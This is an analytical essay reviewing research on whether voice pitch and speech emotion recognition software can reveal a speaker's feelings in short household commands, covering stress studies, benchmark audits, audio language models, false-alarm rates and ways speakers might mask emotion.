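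Vocal fold stiffness probably affects the voice's fundamental frequency (F0) more than subglottic pressure does. In the computer model from *Biomechanical simulation of vocal fold dynamics in adults*, F0 and stiffness had a correlation of 0.986, while nearly all the frequencies occurred within a narrow band of low pressures. Pressure still has a direct effect, according to *Respiratory kinematics and the regulation of subglottic pressure for phonation*, and singers have to control it carefully to stay in tune.

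But tension in the larynx does not always raise pitch. *Mapping Thyroarytenoid and Cricothyroid Activations to Postural and Acoustic Features* cites electrode recordings from four people whose F0 only ever rose with activity in the cricothyroid, but could rise or fall with activity in the thyroarytenoid, a muscle inside the vocal folds. Speakers also use these muscles on purpose, to ask a question or stress a word. Van Puyvelde and colleagues propose that the level of F0 reflects arousal, while its range and variability reflect how much control the speaker keeps. They expect people to differ considerably in both.

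### A card game played by voice

In *Phonatory Changes During Emotion-Inducing Game Events* (2019), Bartók measured how emotion affected actual voice commands. Hungarian speakers played a computer card game in which they guessed aloud whether the next card would be higher or lower. A correct guess took them to the next card in a row of six, and a wrong one ended the row. Before each new row they had to say "haladjunk" ("go on"), and Bartók analysed this command. It suits the question well because the word was always the same and players said it just after winning or losing.

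Bartók classified each result by whether it helped the player and whether it was expected. The second judgement came from a formula based on the probability p that the next card would be higher:

certainty = 2 × |p − 0.5|

The cards ran from 2 to 10 without repeats. If the first card was an 8, two of the eight remaining cards were higher, so the probability p of a higher card was 0.25 and certainty was 0.5. Bartók treated certainty of 0.5 or more as high, so losing after saying "lower" counted as an unexpected failure. If the first card was a 6, p was 0.5 and certainty was zero. A win then counted as unexpected and a loss as expected, although neither result should be surprising at even odds.

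After 5 practice rows, each participant played 32 rows and then read the command aloud five times as a neutral baseline. Bartók excluded two people who might have had voice disorders. That left 17 women and 17 men, aged 18 to 35, and 1,305 commands. Bartók measured pitch from the first two vowels of each command.

The women's F0 was above the baseline after unexpected successes in the game and fell after expected results, especially expected successes. The men's F0 did not change systematically. Bartók suggests that women may react more strongly to emotional events or regulate their reactions differently, but 17 people of each sex are too few to settle that.

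Pitch rose most clearly after lucky wins, so a device that took high pitch for irritation would have done badly here. Surprise affected pitch more than losing did, although Bartók had expected failures to raise it too.

The results for breathiness are harder to interpret. Bartók measured it by comparing the strength of the two lowest harmonics, the component tones of the voice. By this measure, women's voices became less breathy after both unexpected failures and expected successes. Bartók attributes the first change to tenser muscles and the second to relaxation, since pitch was low in the commands that followed expected successes. If both explanations are right, the same reading can have opposite causes.

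Bartók inferred the players' emotions from the cards rather than asking them what they felt. The differences are also averages over many commands. They show that a two-word order, or a single word in Hungarian, can carry some trace of what has just happened to the speaker, but not that anyone could work out what happened from one recording.

### How large the effect is

*The Fundamental Frequency of Voice as a Potential Stress Biomarker* (De Lacerda Veiga, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies that recorded people before and after stress. Some of the 583 participants did arithmetic or put a hand in cold water in a laboratory, while others faced an oral examination or worked shifts in intensive care. The pooled rise in fundamental frequency (F0) was 0.55 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.80. A standard deviation measures how widely recordings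 spread around their average.

The figure is probably too high. Small studies are easier to publish when they find a striking effect than when they find nothing, and the collection was skewed in the way this would cause. De Lacerda Veiga and colleagues used a correction called trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies with weak results are missing and adds hypothetical ones to restore the balance. After the correction added seven studies, the effect fell to 0.17, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.49, and was no longer statistically significant.

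The correction is crude. Small studies may have found larger effects because they used stronger stressors, in which case no studies are missing. The corrected interval also includes everything from no effect to nearly the original estimate. But de Lacerda Veiga and colleagues rated five of the ten studies as having a serious risk of bias, which is another reason not to rely on 0.55.

The effect was 0.79 when people spoke spontaneously, as in interviews, and 0.14 when they recited set material, which was not quite significant. Most voice commands are closer to recited speech. "Turn off the light" has four words in a fixed order, and people who use such a phrase every day have little room to hesitate or change emphasis. Aslan and colleagues' claim that it is difficult or impossible to give a command without exposing emotion looks too strong on this evidence.

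Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap between spontaneous and recited speech. Seven of the eight groups who spoke spontaneously consisted entirely of women, and most of them faced real-life stress. The groups who recited were more often mixed-sex and were nearly always studied in a laboratory. The effect for men was 0.68, close to the women's 0.71. It was not significant, but it rested on only two small groups, so it does not show that men are harder to read.

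Effects measured in standard deviations are easier to picture as the chance that a randomly chosen stressed recording has a higher pitch than a randomly chosen unstressed one. If F0 follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both conditions, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where d is the effect and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The √2 appears because both recordings vary.

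- An effect of 0.17 gives 55 per cent.
- An effect of 0.55 gives 65 per cent.
- An effect of 0.79 gives 71 per cent.

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Even by the most favourable figure, pitch is misleading in nearly three pairs out of ten.

### Arousal without unpleasantness, and the reverse

Reading a set text aloud can show a clear effect of stress when each speaker is compared with themselves. In *Acoustic speech features in social comparison*, Kappen, van der Donckt and colleagues (2022) gave people abstract puzzles and had them read a text aloud between blocks. Participants were told in the first round that they were keeping up with average people, and in the second that they were falling further and further behind high achievers. F0 was higher in the second round, with an effect of 0.65. The stressful round always came second, so fatigue or repetition may have contributed,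 although an additional analysis found no effect of repetition on the voice.

This study probably found a much larger effect than the pooled figure for recited speech partly because the two were calculated differently. Kappen and colleagues used a statistical model that gave each participant their own baseline, so they compared the rise in pitch with the normal variation in one person's pitch. De Lacerda Veiga and colleagues used group averages and standard deviations, which include the much larger differences between people's voices.

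A second experiment by the same laboratory shows how small the rise is in absolute terms. Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, put 66 people through two unpleasant tasks on separate days. One was Cyberball, an online game of catch in which the other players, actually a program, stop throwing the ball to the participant. The other was the Montreal Imaging Stress Task, mental arithmetic under a shrinking time limit, with a bar showing that the participant is doing worse than the group. Each task also had a milder version for comparison. After each version, participants described a screenshot of it aloud.

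Being left out of the game made people feel worse, by 0.60 standard deviations, but did not significantly change their reported stress, the electrical activity of their skin or any measured feature of their voices. The arithmetic worsened their mood by slightly less, 0.48 standard deviations, but also raised reported stress and skin activity. After the arithmetic, F0 rose by 0.42 semitones (an effect size of 0.52), speech became faster and jitter fell. Kappen and colleagues conclude that the voice responds to stress that involves the body and not to negative feeling alone.

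If Kappen and colleagues are right, someone could feel hurt or disappointed while giving a command without these measurements showing it, as long as the feeling did not raise their arousal. The evidence is only suggestive. The interval for F0 after Cyberball ran from −0.20 to 0.50, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers did not compare the two tasks directly because the screenshots differed. Many participants may also have tried to solve the sum on the screen while describing it, which would affect how they spoke.

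Pitch rose in the sample, which included 53 men. This weakens one possible reading of Bartók's results, that men's voices don't respond to stress. A card game may instead not have been stressful enough.

A rise of 0.42 semitones takes a voice from 120 hertz to about 123. The irritable "turn off the light" in the running example rose to 150 hertz, about nine times as far in semitones. A jump that large more likely comes from the speaker raising their voice, which is a display, than from arousal alone. A system that has never heard the speaker before can't use a 3-hertz rise, because two people with calm voices at 120 and 200 hertz already differ by almost 9 semitones.

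### What repeated commands add

A household device that hears the same person repeatedly can learn that person's normal pitch and also average many recordings so that random errors cancel out. If the errors are independent, averaging n recordings divides their spread by √n. Averaging 25 commands would therefore make the effect five times as large relative to the noise, raising it from 0.17 to 0.85.

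But errors in one person's commands are not independent. A cold lowers the voice for a week. Someone who always talks to the kitchen speaker over the noise of an extractor fan will always talk loudly, and a speaker who drawls the word "light" will do so every time. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two commands, averaging n of them multiplies the effect by:

√(n / (1 + (n − 1) × r))

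With r = 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, 25 commands multiply the effect by 1.75 instead of 5. Even an unlimited number would multiply it by only 1.83. The table applies this to the chance that a stressed average is higher than an unstressed one.

| Effect in one recording | One command | 25 commands, independent errors | 25 commands, errors correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 55% | 73% | 58% |
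| 0.55 | 65% | 97% | 75% |
| 0.79 | 71% | over 99% | 84% |

A personal baseline can remove some of the error shared by a speaker's calm and tense commands. If an extractor fan is running during both, subtracting one average from the other cancels its effect. Subtraction does not cancel the effect of a cold that arrives in the same week as a deadline, because the cold changes only the tense commands.

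Averaging many commands also reveals a feeling only if the feeling lasts. If someone gives 25 commands over several days and is irritated during two of them, averaging would hide the irritation along with the noise. Repetition is therefore better suited to detecting a bad mood that lasts a month than one that lasts a minute, and many people would consider the longer one more private.

Li, Maddala and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, followed 289 students for more than two months. An app prompted the students about three times a week to record a voice journal, usually on a harmless subject such as a place they liked to visit, and they chose emojis to show how they felt. Most of the associations between voice and psychological state appeared when Li and colleagues compared students with themselves on other days rather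 than with one another. This supports the idea that a device learns more from a familiar voice.

On days when students felt worse, however, their voices were lower and quieter, the opposite of what happens under acute stress. A recording one standard deviation higher in pitch had 20 per cent lower odds of a more negative rating. A likely reason is that the negative emojis included "sad", "lonely" and "tired", which involve little arousal. A lower pitch than usual would therefore not be enough for a device to distinguish misery from relaxation or sleepiness. The journals were also meant to last from 30 seconds to two minutes, far longer than a command.

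### Whether other features carry more

Defenders of the exposure view can fairly reply that no modern system relies on F0 alone. Several weak cues can add up to a strong one if each adds information the others lack.

Research on single features gives this reply limited support. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of healthy adults and excluded any that used actors. Average F0 rose in 15 of the 19 stress studies that measured it. Results for jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio were inconsistent, and most studies found no link between stress and either jitter or shimmer. Across stress, negative emotion and mental effort, measures of voice quality showed a relationship in 18 of 37 cases, compared with 52 of 69 for pitch, loudness and timing. These counts show which features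 were most often found to change, but not by how much, and any publication bias in the studies also affects the counts.

Speech rate may be an exception. In Kappen and colleagues' arithmetic task, the effect size for speech rate was 1.03, twice that for pitch (F0). But a speaker has little time to speed up in a four-word command, and rate can change for reasons unrelated to emotion.

Menne, Lindsay and colleagues (2025) tested many voice features at once on short sentences in *Voice as objective biomarker of stress*. They had 43 people hold a hand in water at 3 to 5 degrees while a researcher watched and a camera appeared to film them. Another 39 people put a hand in warm water without a camera. Everyone read 20 sentences before and after, and gave saliva samples for measuring cortisol, a hormone released under stress. Cortisol and self-reported anger rose in the cold-water group and fell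 in the other. Both groups read faster the second time, so without the warm-water group the researchers could have mistaken an effect of practice for an effect of stress.

In the cold-water group, changes in several features correlated weakly with changes in cortisol, at about 0.1 to 0.18 in size. Average pitch was not significantly correlated with it. Menne and colleagues then trained classifiers on changes in 65 features to tell which group a person had been in. The best had an area under the curve of 0.55, which means it had a 55% chance of ranking a random member of the cold-water group above a random member of the warm-water group. This score is comparable with the odds worked out earlier, and the 65 features did no better here than F0 alone would do with an effect of 0.17. Menne and colleagues suggest that reading leaves little room for expression, which is also true of most commands.

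*Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of speech emotion recognition against speakers' own reports of their feelings. It used 12,285 phone recordings from 934 students, who had rated their contentment, sadness and energy just before speaking. With the 88 acoustic measurements of the extended Geneva set, predicted and reported feelings correlated at 0.15 for contentment and 0.11 for energy, and the main model could not predict sadness. Predictions from a language model's representation of the transcripts were much more accurate, with correlations of 0.36 for contentment, 0.32 for energy and 0.23 for sadness. Predictions from a neural encoder of the audio were nearly as accurate, probably because the encoder had picked up some of the words.

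Koch and colleagues asked the students to describe their thoughts and feelings, which favours predictions based on words. A command such as "turn off the light" doesn't describe feelings, so it lacks the information that worked best. It would also have been too short for the study, which excluded recordings with fewer than ten words or less than five seconds of speech. Prediction errors generally shrank as recordings grew longer, up to about 30 seconds. However, differences between phones may have obscured emotional cues in the sound, and the models were always tested on people whose recordings were not in the training data. A system with one microphone and one regular user might do better.

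To show that other features carry more information about emotion than F0 does, researchers would need a large set of real commands recorded in homes, with speakers reporting their feelings within moments of speaking. The same commands would have to recur in different moods, so that a model could not infer the mood from the words. The researchers could then compare a model that uses only F0 with one that uses all the features, on the same recordings, both for unfamiliar speakers and for speakers whose normal voice is available as a baseline. They would also have to control for distance from the microphone, background noise and time of day, all of which can vary with mood. Sensors for heart rate or skin activity would help to separate arousal from unpleasantness. Most importantly, the recordings would have to capture ordinary emotions, such as annoyance when a lamp stays on, because the way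 people sound with a hand in ice water is a poor guide to how they sound in everyday situations.

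## How well machines read emotion in strangers' voices

Koch and colleagues compared their software's predictions with what students said they felt. Few tests of SER do this. Researchers usually compare the output with each recording's label, which is either the emotion a director asked an actor to portray or the one listeners chose. Goncalves, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Odyssey 2024*, describe a public contest in which the "ground truth" was the emotion that the most listeners picked.

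A program with 90 per cent accuracy therefore matches the label given by the director or the listeners nine times out of ten. Suppose an irritated man says "turn off the light" in a level voice, and listeners call it neutral. A program that outputs "neutral" is scored as correct, and one that detects the irritation is scored as wrong.

### Speakers the software has never encountered

Many papers report accuracies above 90 per cent on acted speech. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) tested how much of that accuracy remains when the speakers are new. They trained each of seven model configurations from five published papers under two conditions. In the control condition, they split the recordings at random, as many researchers do, so the same actors appeared in both the training and the test data, which is called speaker overlap. In the strict condition, the training data contained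 no recordings of the actors in the test data.

They ran both conditions on three acted collections: the Berlin database (ten speakers), RAVDESS (24) and SAVEE (four). Accuracy fell in all 21 combinations of model and collection, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The table gives the results for three of the seven configurations. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time on RAVDESS and 14.3 per cent on the other two.

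| Model | Collection | Accuracy with speaker overlap | Accuracy on new speakers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | Berlin | 96.8% | 89.9% | 6.9 |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | RAVDESS | 84.7% | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | SAVEE | 84.4% | 58.8% | 25.7 |
| EmoFormer (convolutional network with a transformer) | Berlin | 93.4% | 64.2% | 29.2 |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS | 91.5% | 55.2% | 36.3 |
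| EmoFormer | SAVEE | 89.1% | 29.6% | 59.5 |
| Plain convolutional network | Berlin | 92.5% | 54.9% | 37.6 |
| Plain convolutional network | RAVDESS | 84.7% | 36.9% | 47.8 |
| Plain convolutional network | SAVEE | 88.1% | 25.0% | 63.1 |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu go too far in concluding that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers and not emotions. Every actor in these collections performs every emotion, so knowing who is speaking does not by itself reveal the emotion. When the same actors appear in both the training and test data, a model can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry, which is real information about emotion but of little use for anyone else.

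Some of the drop also comes from how several of the original teams prepared their data. They added copies of each recording with altered pitch, speed or background noise, and only then split the data into training and test sets, so a model could train on one version of a recording and be tested on another. The four configurations with such copies lost 29.2 to 63.1 points, and the three without them lost 6.9 to 31.4. The two groups also differ in design, so the copies may not explain the whole gap. Another problem is that SAVEE has so few speakers that holding one out for the test leaves at most three to learn from. But a shortage of speakers cannot explain the whole drop, because EmoFormer fell from 80.4 to 49.6 per cent on a collection with 107 speakers.

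The wav2vec model did much better than the rest. It was "frozen", meaning that its encoder, pre-trained on 960 hours of unlabeled speech, stayed unchanged while a small classifier on top learned the emotion labels. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that pre-training may already have removed much of what distinguishes one speaker from another, but they tested only one such model. Its 89.9 per cent on the Berlin database is partly due to how the recordings were selected, since the database's builders kept only those in which most listeners recognised the emotion. On SAVEE, the same model got about four recordings in ten wrong.

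These results count against a strong version of the misreading view, because a score of 70.8 per cent on strangers' voices is far above chance. But only the speakers were new. The recording conditions, the style of acting and the ten sentences of the Berlin database stayed the same, and all of these would change at once for a voice system used in a kitchen.

### What a provider gains from past recordings

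A company that has handled someone's commands for months could use its familiarity with that person's voice to read their emotions more accurately. The original wav2vec experiment, by Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, gives some idea of how much this could help. On RAVDESS, with speakers absent from the training data, accuracy was 75.7 per cent when they put all voices on one common scale and 84.3 per cent when they rescaled the measurements to each test speaker's own average and spread.

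Baah-Mensah and Owusu treat the higher figure as contaminated. They are right about systems meant to work on strangers, which would not have those averages. A home assistant could calculate them from enough recordings of the same person, without emotion labels. It would probably gain less than 8.6 points, because each actor had recorded the full set of emotions, while a household's recordings would be mostly unremarkable speech.

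A provider could go further and train a model on the user's own voice, which would be closer to the audit's control condition. The provider would need emotion labels for this, and few people label their own commands. It might use behaviour as a rough substitute, for example by treating a command as irritated if the user had already given it twice.

### Podcasts instead of actors

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that attracted 93 research teams. It used spontaneous speech from podcasts and kept the test speakers out of the training data. The segments were longer than most voice commands, at 3 to 11 seconds (*Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, 2025). At least five listeners labeled each segment.

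One task was to choose among eight emotions. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, won it by combining 14 models, most of which used a transcript as well as the sound. Their system was right 43.2 per cent of the time on a test with equal numbers of each emotion, where guessing would score 12.5 per cent. Its macro-F1 was 0.432. For an emotion such as anger, F1 combines the share of "angry" labels that are correct with the share of angry recordings that the system finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the emotions, giving rare and common ones equal weight. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, report that the best team in the 2024 contest reached about 0.35.

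Accuracy figures from this kind of data are easy to misread because they depend on the mix of emotions. The training set has 65,164 recordings with one of the eight labels, and 29,243 of them are neutral. A program that always output "neutral" would be right on 45 per cent of them, more than the winner scored on the balanced test. On a validation set rich in neutral recordings, Feng and colleagues' own best system had an accuracy of 57 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.431, and a company could quote either figure for the same product.

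The test was also easier than everyday life in one respect. The organisers left out recordings that listeners could not agree how to label, but a voice assistant has to handle such speech too. Among the training recordings, 15,932, or about 19 per cent, had no agreed label.

The other task was to predict listeners' ratings of arousal, valence and dominance. The organisers scored it with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which reaches 1 only if the predictions x equal the ratings y:

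CCC = 2 × cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

The last term penalises a system that ranks the recordings correctly but scores all of them too high. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the winning system, reports 0.683 for arousal, 0.642 for valence and 0.498 for dominance.

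The models predicted valence nearly as well as arousal, probably in part because the speakers' words contained clues to it. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues added a transcript to one of their models, its score on the validation set rose from 0.700 to 0.733 for valence, but only from 0.653 to 0.669 for arousal. Even the model without a transcript could have picked up some words from the audio. "Turn off the light" contains no such clues, so these scores probably overstate how well a system could judge the pleasantness of a routine command.

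Lertpetchpun and colleagues also gave a model a numerical description of each speaker's voice, and its average score fell from 0.659 to 0.636. They attribute the drop to their data. About a quarter of the speakers supplied 80 per cent of the recordings, so the model fitted those people too closely, and the voice descriptions did not group recordings by speaker. The study did not test whether past recordings help when a system compares a speaker with their own normal voice, as a household device could.

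### Forty emotions and experts who disagree

*EMONET-VOICE* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested finer distinctions, using a list of 40 emotions that included embarrassment, longing and concentration. A speech generator performed scenes in 11 synthetic voices and four languages, and experts with psychology degrees judged whether a given emotion was absent, mild or intense in each of 12,600 recordings.

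The best model, built by Schuhmann and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, so it accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost exactly as well without special training. Averaged over all the models, the correlation was 0.62 for teasing, 0.59 for embarrassment and 0.54 for anger, but only 0.12 for concentration and for emotional numbness. The researchers attribute this to arousal, saying that excited states change the voice more. The pattern is not consistent, however, since the correlation was higher for sadness (0.46) than for elation or fear.

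The experts often disagreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that models cannot be expected to exceed human consensus, and that the models' failures may reflect ambiguous recordings. Because the experts disagreed, a "wrong" answer in this test is sometimes just a different opinion. The audio was synthetic, so no speaker was feeling anything, and the test measures only whether software and experts form the same impression of a performance.

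### Words or tone

An audio language model can infer emotion from what someone says and how they say it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a test called LISTEN to separate the two, described in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* In one part, actors speak emotionally neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", with various emotions. The recordings in the test last 3.5 seconds on average, so this part is fairly similar to household commands.

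The five models that could process sound identified the right emotion from the audio of the neutral sentences 16.5 to 34.9 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, and improved to 41.7 per cent when it also received the transcript. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model from China, fell from 34.0 to 19.8 per cent with the transcript, perhaps because it gave more weight to the neutral words than to the voice.

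The models did no better with laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds. They scored between 15.7 and 22.7 per cent, less than the 32.6 per cent they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. If Patel and colleagues are right that a groan carries more raw feeling than a sentence, these models made poor use of the most revealing part of the recording.

When words and tone expressed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8 per cent from the transcript alone and 37.6 per cent from the audio, so removing the tone did not lower its score. Someone who says "turn off the stupid light" in a flat voice would therefore hide little from a model that works this way, because the word "stupid" remains. Given only neutral transcripts, the same five models answered "neutral" between 81 and 97 per cent of the time, so a speaker who says "turn off the light" gives them little evidence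 of emotion except the voice.

Not every model leans on words. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, played models the same sentences in seven speaking styles, among them happy, sad, whispered and laughing, and asked them to describe the tone. They then calculated how far the answers depended on the sentence and how far on the style, using normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

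reliance on words = NMI(answer, sentence) / (NMI(answer, sentence) + NMI(answer, style))

Qwen2-Audio scored 0.98 on this measure of reliance on words and Chroma scored 0.84, while Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 0.27. Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, even when the speaker was laughing. The measure overstates reliance on words because there were far more sentences than styles, but the gap between the two Qwen models remained when Koduru and colleagues corrected for this.

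Qwen2.5-Omni responded to the sound in this test but did badly with it in LISTEN. The results are compatible, because a model can respond to a voice without naming the emotion correctly. Qwen2.5-Omni identified 94 per cent of the whispered recordings and 85 per cent of the laughing ones, but only 44 per cent of the happy ones and 30 per cent of the sad ones. Whispering and laughter are much more obvious than irritation in a short command.

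Specialised emotion software can depend on words too. *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) reports that models that process the full waveform scored below chance when the training data paired particular sentences with particular emotions and the pairing was misleading in the test. The models had partly learned the sentences instead of the emotions.

### Tone that stays inside the model

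A model can retain information about a speaker's tone even when it answers wrongly. Koduru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers that each model computes from the audio, then tested them on new speakers. The classifiers identified the speaking style 82 to 85 per cent of the time, while the models' own answers were right only 20 to 54 per cent of the time.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, traced the loss in four models, using recordings with the same or nearly the same words and different prosody. They gave each model the transcript alone, the transcript with a written note about the tone, and the audio, and measured how much of the benefit of the note the audio provided:

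recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with note − transcript alone)

If a model recognises anger in 10 per cent of angry recordings from the transcript, 90 per cent with the note and 50 per cent from the audio, the audio recovers half of the note's benefit. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, Peng and Nuchged could read the correct tone from the model's late layers. In seven, the answers from audio still fell short of those with the note. Editing a model's internal numbers at a single layer could usually push it towards the missing answer, but this biased it in one direction without making it better at telling tones apart. In Phi-4, by contrast, the audio encoder lost most of the emotion in same-word recordings before the language model received it.

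This is less reassuring for privacy than the low scores in LISTEN. A user who gets a bland reply to an irritable command cannot conclude that the system failed to detect the irritation. Anyone who runs the model can train a small classifier on its internal numbers to detect it, and a later version of the model may use the same information in its replies.

These tests also don't cover the newest products. Chen and colleagues tested nothing later than Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Omni, and the two 2026 papers examine small models with public weights. Google has since announced improvements in how its models understand tone, so Gemini 3.8 Live may read emotion in a user's voice better than the tested models did.

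### What models refuse to infer

Some commercial systems give no rating for many recordings. In Schuhmann and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio gave none for 27.6 per cent of the recordings, and the voice service of Hume, a company that specialises in emotion, gave none for 39.2 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated every recording. Schuhmann and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety rules about sensitive states such as intoxication. That can only be part of the reason, because Hume's service accepted no more than five seconds of audio and did not cover every emotion on the list. The results for GPT-4o Audio also have blanks for gratitude and hope, which are hardly sensitive, but include ratings for sexual lust.

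*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could infer eight attributes from more than 22,000 real recordings: age, gender, health, weight, education, income, social stratum and accent. It did not test emotion, so the results cannot show how readily these models would label someone as angry. Safeguards varied by model and by attribute. GPT-4o Audio refused every question about weight and 63 per cent of those about gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61 per cent of questions about income but under 2 per cent of those about gender, which it answered correctly 94 per cent of the time.

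The twelve attributes in *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also don't include emotion. Wang, Yang and colleagues had no recordings with personality labels for an early experiment on personality, so they used the acted emotions in RAVDESS as a stand-in. But when an actor sounds fearful on instruction, that doesn't show whether the actor is a fearful person.

When a voice model refuses to name a speaker's emotion, the refusal blocks only direct questions. It does not remove information about tone from the model's internal representations, and the company can still send the same recording to a separate speech emotion recognition (SER) program.

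### Who gets the wrong labels

An overall score can hide large differences between speakers. In the audit by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, the wav2vec model's accuracy on SAVEE had a standard deviation of 11 points across speakers. All four speakers were men, so SAVEE cannot be used to test whether the model is less accurate for women.

The challenge papers by Chatzichristodoulou, Lertpetchpun, Feng and their colleagues give scores for all speakers together, without separate figures by gender, accent or disability. Overall scores can hide poor results for a small group, because it has little effect on the average. Suppose a yes-or-no detector is right 81.6 per cent of the time for most people but only half the time, no better than chance, for the one person in twenty whose speech a stroke has altered. Its overall accuracy is still 80 per cent.

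Lertpetchpun and colleagues trained one model to predict gender as well as emotion, which raised its average score from 0.659 to 0.661. This gain is too small to matter, and it does not show whether the model was equally accurate for men and women.

The evidence about language is better, but it comes from human listeners. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites several studies in which people recognised emotions in foreign languages more often than chance. Scherer found that they do worse when the language is less similar to their own. Software that learned from ratings of English podcasts would probably also do better than chance in other languages, but worse than in English. Schuhmann and colleagues had recordings in English, German, Spanish and French but left comparisons between languages and between voices for later work.

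There is at least a plausible reason why disability would affect accuracy. If a system treats a loud, high, varied voice as a sign of arousal, it will tend to underrate arousal in someone whose illness has flattened their speech. It could also overrate arousal every day in someone with a naturally strained voice. Comparing speakers with their own past recordings should reduce both errors. People with unusual voices therefore have a reason to want the provider to keep those recordings, even though keeping them makes everyone's emotions easier to read.

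### What an alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if it looks for something rare. Take a hypothetical distress detector with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that it flags 80 per cent of distressed speakers, and a specificity of 80 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes over 80 per cent of the others. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 speakers are distressed. The detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 who are not distressed, so only 40 of its 230 alarms are right, or about 17 per cent. In general:

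share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If 20 per cent of speakers are distressed, half of the alarms are right. If 1 per cent are distressed, only about 4 per cent of the alarms are right. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of distressed and calm recordings, 80 per cent of the alarms would be right, so a developer who looked only at that test would not see that most alarms are wrong when distress is rare.

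This detector is also better than those in the stress experiments. If its scores for calm and distressed speakers follow normal distributions with equal spread, it has an 88 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen distressed speaker above a randomly chosen calm one. Menne and colleagues' best classifier reached 55 per cent on its own task. Even so, a person who is never distressed and gives 20 commands a day would set off about four false alarms daily.

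A detector can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false. A crisis line might accept five unnecessary calls to reach one person in danger, but a manager who believed the same alarms about employees would be wrong about most of them. The detector is much more useful for ruling distress out, since about 99 per cent of the people it does not flag are not distressed, though it misses 10 of the 50 who are.

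A provider could wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If the errors were independent, this would flag 32 of the 50 distressed speakers and 38 of the others, so 46 per cent of the double alarms would be correct. But software that classifies a voice as strained on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday, so the second alarm may only repeat the first error.

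## Whether speakers can hide feeling by acting

A speaker who doesn't want such labels, right or wrong, can try to control their voice. Aslan and colleagues call this "voice acting", and players did it throughout the spaceship game, in which only one of the two ships responded to tone. The 14 players were students and staff at a Danish university. The researchers told them they could try cheering that ship up or insulting it, but did not explain what effect each tone would have.

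Players found the responsive ship more stimulating than the other but less dependable. They also found it harder to understand and learn, rating it −0.1 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.7 for the other ship. In interviews, some blamed the effort of performing. One said, "I had to force myself to speak in a certain way." Another described voice acting as an extra layer on top of the command, and a third complained of feeling that you "always have to be on".

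The performances did not always work. One player shouted "stop," which made the ship speed up. Another faked a laugh, then laughed for real at the ship's reaction, so the feeling then matched the act.

The game could not test whether acting masks emotion, because the players were acting to move a spaceship, not to hide their feelings. Someone who sounded furious may have been enjoying the game. The study suggests that people can change an SER score on purpose, at least roughly, but doing so while feeling something else may be much harder.

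### Four tactics

Suppose the irritated speaker in the running example wants to hide the irritation from the device. The speaker could try at least four things.

| Tactic | Example | What it could hide | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening the voice | Saying "turn off the light" quietly, on an even pitch | Much of the arousal in pitch, loudness and pace | Finer changes in voice quality, and a voice flatter than usual |
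| Substituting another emotion | Saying it brightly | The unpleasantness of the feeling | Arousal, which delight and anger share |
| Exaggerating | Groaning theatrically at every command | Which complaints are sincere | A record full of apparent anger |
| Staying silent or typing | Using the wall switch or an app | All vocal tone | Any typed words, the time, and the change of habit |

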